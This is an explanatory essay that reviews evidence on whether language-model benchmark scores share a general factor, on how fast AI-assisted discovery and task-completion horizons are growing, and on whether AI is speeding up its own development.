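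Some of the studies instead use factor analysis, a closely related method that sets aside variation specific to a single benchmark and divides up only the variation that benchmarks share. Its percentages are shares of this common variance, so they cannot be compared with shares of total variance.

### The study of 591 models

Most later work starts from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered common sense, reading, history, ethics, medicine and several kinds of school mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, higher than the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared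 with 40 to 50% in people.

The comparison with people favours the models. People tire and can't answer thousands of questions, so chance affects their scores more and weakens the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also very similar. Nine of the twelve came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none involved shapes or space. The three scores for specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they are practically scores from the same test.

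Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as psychologists do in people. That model failed, and they found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge and reading. They also left open whether the general factor is intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which several of the later studies use, are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as separate models overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in a study of more than 4,000 entries that compared six possible structures. The structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-back answers at least as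 well as any other. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the gains from size on one benchmark sometimes went with losses on another.

### Taking away size

Size is an obvious possible reason that scores rise together. Language models can differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, far more than human brains do, and a large model will usually beat a small one at everything. In the study of 591 models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters.

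Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the influence of model size. For each of the leaderboard's 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal and logical puzzles, he fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its size. He then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains.

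Ordinary factor analysis gave Kearns one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, while his own model, which includes size, gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. He therefore makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor had been a stand-in for size. But his model also stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, where percentages bunch together, and his other results suggest that this stretching produced the second large factor. When he stretched the scores but left size out, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The number of large factors in a set of benchmarks can apparently depend on how the analyst scales the percentages.

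More computing power seems to improve models mainly along one dimension. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that on the same leaderboard, only the first principal component clearly rises with the computation used in training, while the second and third are almost flat.

### Taking away the date

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because few people run old tests on new models and many newer tests did not exist when the early models came out. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these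 models' scores on the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, it accounted for 77%, and the correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positive.

The title refers to how this share changed over time. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, using four benchmarks. The share was 79% for models released up to February 2023, 92% for the following year, 80% for the middle of 2024, and 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He explains the change by saying that laboratories at first all trained larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise.

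The evidence for this explanation is limited because the four groups contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see what chance could produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in 5% of shuffles, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. The 64% for reasoning models is therefore compatible with a weaker general factor, an unchanged one or none, and Krakauer treats it only as a description. His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods on all five benchmarks, but with only seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could account for much of the fall.

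Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. Once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that ability in one area comes at the expense of another. But the negative correlations mostly follow from the calculation itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average in programming has to be below it somewhere else. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like. Which pairs stayed positively correlated is more informative, because the calculation doesn't determine that. Competition mathematics stayed correlated with graduate science, and school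 arithmetic with programming.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the newest and most careful of these studies. It uses a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models under the same conditions. Each entry is a model at one reasoning-effort setting, and 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

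The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half the variation in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial drop and reported that the result missed it. The 0.1-point shortfall hardly matters, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which includes zero. With one entry per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

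Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer through typed commands. These four formed no factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen, though a sceptic might expect them to separate from the exam-style tests. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average under linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse under methods based on decision trees.

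| Study | Models and tests | First dimension | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% of total variance | None made |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard, 19 tasks | 72% of common variance | Average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 without size |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% of total variance | 77% without date |
| Zhu | 96 entries, 12 tests | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% without date |

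*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75% of the total variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores come from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's do, so its agreement with Zhu is weaker support than independent tests would give.

### One scale for all models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind, because no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum.

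Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that is small if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and one a unit below scores 12%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both, much as tennis rankings compare players who have never met.

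Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. Their method assumes that ability has one dimension, so the smooth ranking it produces is no evidence that this is true. The errors in its predictions are a better test of that assumption. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than it predicted at repairing software and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

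Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5 reached about 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate for that reason alone.

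In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined what a single number leaves out. The first component explained only about half the variance, far below Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because Burnham used many more benchmarks, and more varied ones. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague told Burnham, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

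*Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software persists in recent models, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general level in mathematics. Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents, and the scores reflect that focus. The general factor therefore can't fully explain how models perform, because a company can also shape its models' strengths.

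### Leading together and speeding up together

A correlation between two benchmarks shows whether the same models lead on both, but not whether scores on both rise at the same speed. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 10, 11 and 12 on another, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the first score has tripled and the second has risen by only a fifth.

The best evidence here on the speed of progress is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, METR's time horizon (the length of task that an AI completes half the time), and WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checks how well each predicted the following months.

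Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. On the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because companies had not aimed their training at anything like its restrictive conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

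One of the eight curves, which Epoch AI labels a "singularity" model, was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It did not clearly outperform the others. Several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, and no growth rate could be determined. The simplest explanation is that a new technique arrived in 2024 and progress then continued along a steeper line. That would be a single acceleration, whereas in I. J. Good's argument each improvement speeds up the next.

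The three measures that accelerated are also less independent than they look. All rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the general index shares some tests with the mathematics index. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point represents the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale, which it may not. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the general index to IQ, on which a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100.

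Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software, but they cannot show whether the two fields advance equally fast. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so parallel lines on a graph would not be evidence of equal progress.

### Why there is a common factor at all

Some of the common factor clearly arises because later models are better at everything, but the date adjustments by Krakauer and Zhu left most of it in place. Model size may explain some of what remained. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 together with two smaller versions, and Epoch AI rates the three at 150, 146 and 141. They share a release date, so adjusting for date doesn't remove the gap between them. When Zhu adjusted for both date and training computation in the 58 models with known figures, the general factor's share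 fell by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points for date alone, which suggests that such small samples can't settle much.

Chess programs improved for decades without improving at anything else, so it is not trivial that newer language models have improved at law, arithmetic and programming together. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but adjusting the scores for release date removes it along with any coincidence of timing. The adjusted figures are right for a customer choosing between two models released in the same month. The raw figures are more useful for judging whether progress in different fields has gone together, though they don't show why.

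Burnham describes the two remaining explanations for why scores rise together as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI's benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

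The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests can correlate without any single ability behind them if each draws on many small skills and the tests overlap. Language models fit his description well, since most have learned from much the same web pages. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar case with a robot that has to play handball, badminton and polo. Its engineer can train it on all three games and get a good all-round player without supposing that it has athletic intelligence. They also argue that learning related tasks together makes performance on new ones more dependable.

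The evidence for the contingent world includes Claude's uneven profile and the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general improvement raised performance in those industries anyway. WeirdML provides evidence for both views. Progress on it did not speed up when progress did on the tests that companies had trained for. But its weight in Burnham's first component is nearly as large as that of a test of graduate-level science, 0.26 against 0.30. Models that lead on other tests generally lead on WeirdML too, even though few developers had its task in mind.

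An experiment would be better evidence than any of these correlations. Chinchilla's broad gains from a better balance of network size and training text are close to an experimental result. They are good evidence of a deep connection in the first stage of training, but not evidence about reinforcement learning, which has driven the faster progress since 2024. Burnham suggests testing models on something very unusual to see whether the general factor still predicts their scores, but outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training.

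The same graph leads to different forecasts in the two worlds. If the connection is deep, better mathematics should also improve judgement about research, making Good's loop easier to start. If it is contingent, models can still improve in every area for years, but only if somebody pays for the data and computing power each area needs, and a fall in investment would slow progress in all of them at once.

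### No single ladder

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that humans and machines are too different to be placed on a single scale. People learn all the time by acting in the world, and their goals come from needs such as food, sleep and company. A language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, and it has no needs. Riemer and Peter therefore consider it meaningless to ask which is more intelligent.

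This is compatible with a general factor, because the studies compare models only with other models. Among cars, acceleration, top speed and towing power tend to rise with engine size, but that doesn't give us a way to rank a horse on the same scale. The argument counts against reading an index score of 162 as a step past human intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to the claim of a shared cause, which concerns whether progress in one field predicts progress in another. Good's loop doesn't require a common scale either, only a machine that is good at designing machines.

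Riemer and Peter do draw attention to abilities that correlations between test scores can't capture. If every model fails a test, or every model passes it, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. The general factor therefore leaves out things that a child can do and no model can, however many there are.

The tables also leave out specialised systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaZero, because they cannot answer law exam questions. The general factor therefore describes only systems built to be general. It would be considerably weaker if the tables included a few hundred specialised systems, each with a high score on one test and zeros on the others.

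Too few models have reached many of the milestones to show whether those abilities go with others. When one model out of a hundred proves a famous conjecture, the correlation between that result and any other test score depends almost entirely on that model. Several more models would have to manage something similar before anyone could calculate whether the ability goes with the others. The results that executives cite as signs of a singularity are the newest and rarest, so these correlations offer the least guidance about them.

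## Which kinds of discovery and work have sped up

A rise in the rate of discovery would be better evidence of progress than a rise in benchmark scores, because someone already knows the answers to a benchmark. Counting everything found in a field would also avoid some of the selection effect, because the count includes years when little was found as well as the results announced in press releases.

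In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, plotted public records of discoveries over time, whether made by people or AI, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. Reports of new security flaws had risen sharply and solutions to mathematical problems had risen somewhat, while well-known algorithms were improving at about their usual pace. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

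### Security flaws, theorems and algorithms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Known vulnerabilities are easy to count because public databases give each one a number and a date.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Annual rate against 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
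| OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI is credited with only part of this increase. Without the findings that may have come from AI, OpenSSL's rate would still have more than tripled and Firefox's would have risen about two and a half times. Either many people used AI and didn't mention it, or they searched harder, perhaps because they expected attackers to use AI.

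Many of the flaws are also minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were in the lowest class of severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, but those that attackers had used grew by only 10%. That gap may close, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

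Discoveries in mathematics are harder to count. The main online archive received 377 new papers in combinatorics in January 2026 and 743 in July, against a monthly average of 368 in 2025, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery, and AI makes papers easier to write. METR therefore used lists of open problems that mathematicians had already drawn up, so that nobody could choose a problem after finding the answer. In 2026, AI helped to settle two of these problems and half of a third. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from a list Stephen Smale published in 1998. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions. The other two problems, including the half-settled one, came from Ben Green's list of 100.

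Green's list also gives a rough baseline. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In 2026 they or AI settled two and a half more, including one with no credit to AI. At the old rate, chance alone would produce three or more solutions by mid-August in about one year out of nine, so the 2026 count is weak evidence of acceleration. The much longer list of Paul Erdős's problems shows a clearer rise. But METR dated the solutions by the year papers were published, against the advice of the mathematician who keeps the list, and it can't explain why solutions had already increased in 2024.

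These counts predate the autumn, so they omit the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November. The problem is on Smale's list, David Hilbert's 1900 list and the Clay Institute's list of million-dollar problems.

For algorithms, METR followed seven long-running records and found no clear change in any of them:

- Stockfish, the chess program, has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on the Elo scale, enough for each year's version to score about 57% against the last. Its developers credit a language model with exactly one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
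- The matrix-multiplication exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered it from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, and six improvements since 2010 have taken off only another 0.0024. All of these proofs were by people.
- In the nanoGPT contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI has made five contributions, a fairly small share of the total progress.
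- In a similar contest with small photographs, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not unusually large by the contest's own history.

The remaining three records, for compressing text and for solving a common type of planning problem, contain no improvement credited to AI.

### Why flaws and not algorithms

METR offers four possible explanations: how much people spend on AI in each field, how hard the field is for AI, how much of the progress anyone discloses, and how good the data are.

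Spending could explain much of why the discovery of software vulnerabilities has sped up more than work on algorithms. Anthropic announced up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while a volunteer chess project has no such budget. If spending is the main reason, the same amount spent on algorithms would produce a similar surge.

Difficulty is just as plausible an explanation. Old software contains many flaws that nobody has looked for, whereas Stockfish's developers have been testing small changes for 13 years. An agent that can read a million lines of code without getting tired has an advantage at finding flaws. But AI does help with optimisation when people use it for that. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that a simple model had beaten the record on all five optimisation problems they tried, at little expense. In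 METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This was a small pilot, but it makes the flat public records harder to explain by difficulty alone.

Secrecy is most likely to hide progress in AI companies' own algorithms, because a cheaper way to train a model is a trade secret, while a company gains little by hiding a flaw in OpenSSL. Google DeepMind has disclosed that its AlphaEvolve system sped up one component of Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and there may be many more such gains that remain undisclosed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because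 Anthropic redacted it. But secrecy can't explain why progress on Stockfish hasn't sped up, because its developers publish every change.

Poor data can't explain it either. Noise tends to hide a change of pace, but Stockfish has one of the cleanest records because every new version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent. The Erdős problems have some of the least reliable dates and still show a rise.

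### How long a task an AI can finish

Discoveries are too rare and too different from one another to give a single rate of progress, so most arguments about pace rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

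METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The model that METR fits to the results is, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it,

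ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by 1.39/β doublings. If β is 0.7, that is two doublings, so an AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a half-hour horizon at 80%.

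A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, so length only partly predicts whether an AI will complete a particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

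*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks took a person that long. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest.

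In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That would be a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

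### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Most human times in the new set are also estimates, as Faisal notes, but a consistent error in them would not change the trend. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times would be too short on the tasks that separate the newest models, which could change the doubling time.

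Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models released up to May 2026. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose nearly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight line did.

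They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. They also found that a direct estimate of each AI's ability, made without reference to human time, rises almost exactly as METR's chart does once put on the same scale. But they see no reason why longer tasks should continue the old pattern. Going from a week to a month might be another flat stretch, or much steeper than anything so far, and we can't work out which from the doubling time alone. Anyone who forecasts that models will soon do a year's work because they can now do a week's is assuming that these steps are alike.

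Both reanalyses use tasks that a program can mark, so neither can show how well the horizon describes other kinds of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It similarly treats horizons as useful summaries of success on a particular benchmark, which depend on who sets the human times and which tasks are included.

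### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November set also contains tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

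Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. A year earlier, METR rated all models "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Evidently, a researcher still would not want to use a borderline design. METR has too few such tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects the rate to remain difficult to measure.

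The gap fits the way companies train reasoning models, by rewarding answers that a program can check. Suppose instead that a grader has to choose the better of two research plans and is right 60% of the time. If a correct choice counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, this grader averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a perfect grader averages 1. The number of comparisons needed to average out the grader's random errors grows with the inverse square of that average, so training needs about 25 times as many as with a perfect grader. More comparisons don't help with consistent errors, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly prefers. And where the only reliable test is to carry out the plan, there will be very few comparisons.

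Uneven results are therefore compatible with a shared cause. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks should produce faster progress where answers are easier to check reliably. If each success depended on its own set of tricks, we would have no reason to expect that pattern. METR's earlier work on other fields also fits a shared cause, because it found similar exponential growth in time horizons from very different starting levels.

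Not all the evidence fits this pattern. METR found that the time a task takes people was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding video, so the measure doesn't work well there. The algorithm records are harder to explain. A chess program's strength and a training run's length are about as easy to verify as anything can be, but progress on neither record has accelerated. Easy checking may be necessary for rapid progress but not enough. A model that has learned from thousands of problems with known solutions may be little help with a record that nobody knows how to beat.

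### Freelance projects and office work

Testing AI agents on paid work is one way to see how far the gains extend beyond automatic tests. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and evaluators judged whether the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

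This is a large improvement on work that a person had to judge, and it counts against the idea that AI has improved only where a program can check the answer. Most of the projects still failed. A freelance project also resembles a test in that the client has to describe the job fully enough for a stranger to do it. Employees rely on things that nobody writes down, such as why a colleague abandoned the same idea last year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index.

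*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the widest gap between tests and work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared forecasts of AI's time horizon with figures for how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. For the same models, horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's for those models. For the best model on 1 September, the estimate from Epoch AI's index was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

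Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives 9 minutes at Google. Faisal quotes the same 9 minutes for Google but an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, which would lower OpenAI's ratio from 133 to 100. The 26.7-hour estimate is less certain than either internal horizon because Naam's source derived it from scores on other tests, and METR's own measurements were unreliable above 16 hours until the new tasks arrived in November.

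Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam used. It gives a 46% success rate on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Combining that with the 80% success rate at 12 minutes in METR's formula gives β ≈ 0.4 and a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is also a 50% horizon, as METR's main figures usually are, the gap at that level is about twentyfold.

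By this rough calculation, an OpenAI agent fails one time in five at tasks that would take a researcher 12 minutes, but succeeds nearly half the time at tasks that would take an afternoon. Its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so length can't be the main reason it fails. Missing context would explain this better, because even a short task goes wrong if the agent doesn't know what the researcher has in mind. METR had already warned that its tasks were "cleaner" than real work, and that its horizons described what a new employee or an outside contractor could do, not an experienced employee. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of office work, but much weaker evidence against the chart itself.

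He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than forecast. This comparison is less secure, because people choose which tasks to hand over, and they hand over harder ones as agents improve. Two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in how much their instructions leave out, so the success rate at a given task length could stay flat even as agents got better. OpenAI did say in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work.

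The same report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that last a few days. This doesn't contradict the 46% result on tasks of two to four hours, since "able to" doesn't specify a success rate. But anyone who heard only the announcement would probably have expected a better result.

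### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world much as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish better methods, useful products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products, each with its own speed limit. Factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came some forty years later, once owners had rebuilt the factories to give each machine its own motor, and managers and workers had learned to use the new layout. On this view, a model can pass every test in medicine long before hospitals have worked out who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

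Narayanan applied the argument to AI research in September 2026, in response to a chart of how much of its work Anthropic had automated. He wrote that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, making faster progress or starting an intelligence explosion. He cites programming as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks that is hard to specify. The low success rates inside OpenAI and Google fit this account.

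A common reply is that sceptics have a poor record. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that capabilities will stall. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on a stall, because it is about how long capable models take to change the way people work.

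AI adoption is slow for reasons that don't apply everywhere. A hospital has to deal with regulators, patients and old computer systems. Somebody looking for a flaw in OpenSSL needs only the code and a model, and the annual rate of discovery there rose elevenfold within months. AI companies also face few of the hospital's obstacles. They can give a new model to their own engineers before releasing it and reorganise the work around it without asking customers.

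Narayanan's human bottleneck would remain even there, but the work could still speed up greatly. If people have to do a tenth of the work on a new model themselves, making the rest instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of ten. If they have to do half of it, AI can at most double the pace.

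## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

AI can speed up a laboratory's work without starting a singularity, since the pace may double once and then stay level for years. In Good's argument, the pace has to keep rising, with each model speeding up work on its successor. Whether that happens depends on how much an improved model contributes to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

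### From a steady trend to a loop

A steady exponential trend can still take AI a long way, but anyone can forecast it by extending the trend, whereas Vinge's singularity is a point where forecasts fail. A company can also sustain such a trend without help from AI by hiring more researchers and buying more chips each year.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simplified form, with AI capability as a single quantity A, it is

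growth rate of A = k · L^λ · A^(−β),

where L is research effort and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If it is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.41 times the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size slows to half its former pace once A has doubled.

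L depends on recruitment while people do the research, but it grows with A when AI does the research. If L grows in proportion to A, so that a model twice as capable supplies twice the effort, the growth rate is k · A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if β is larger.
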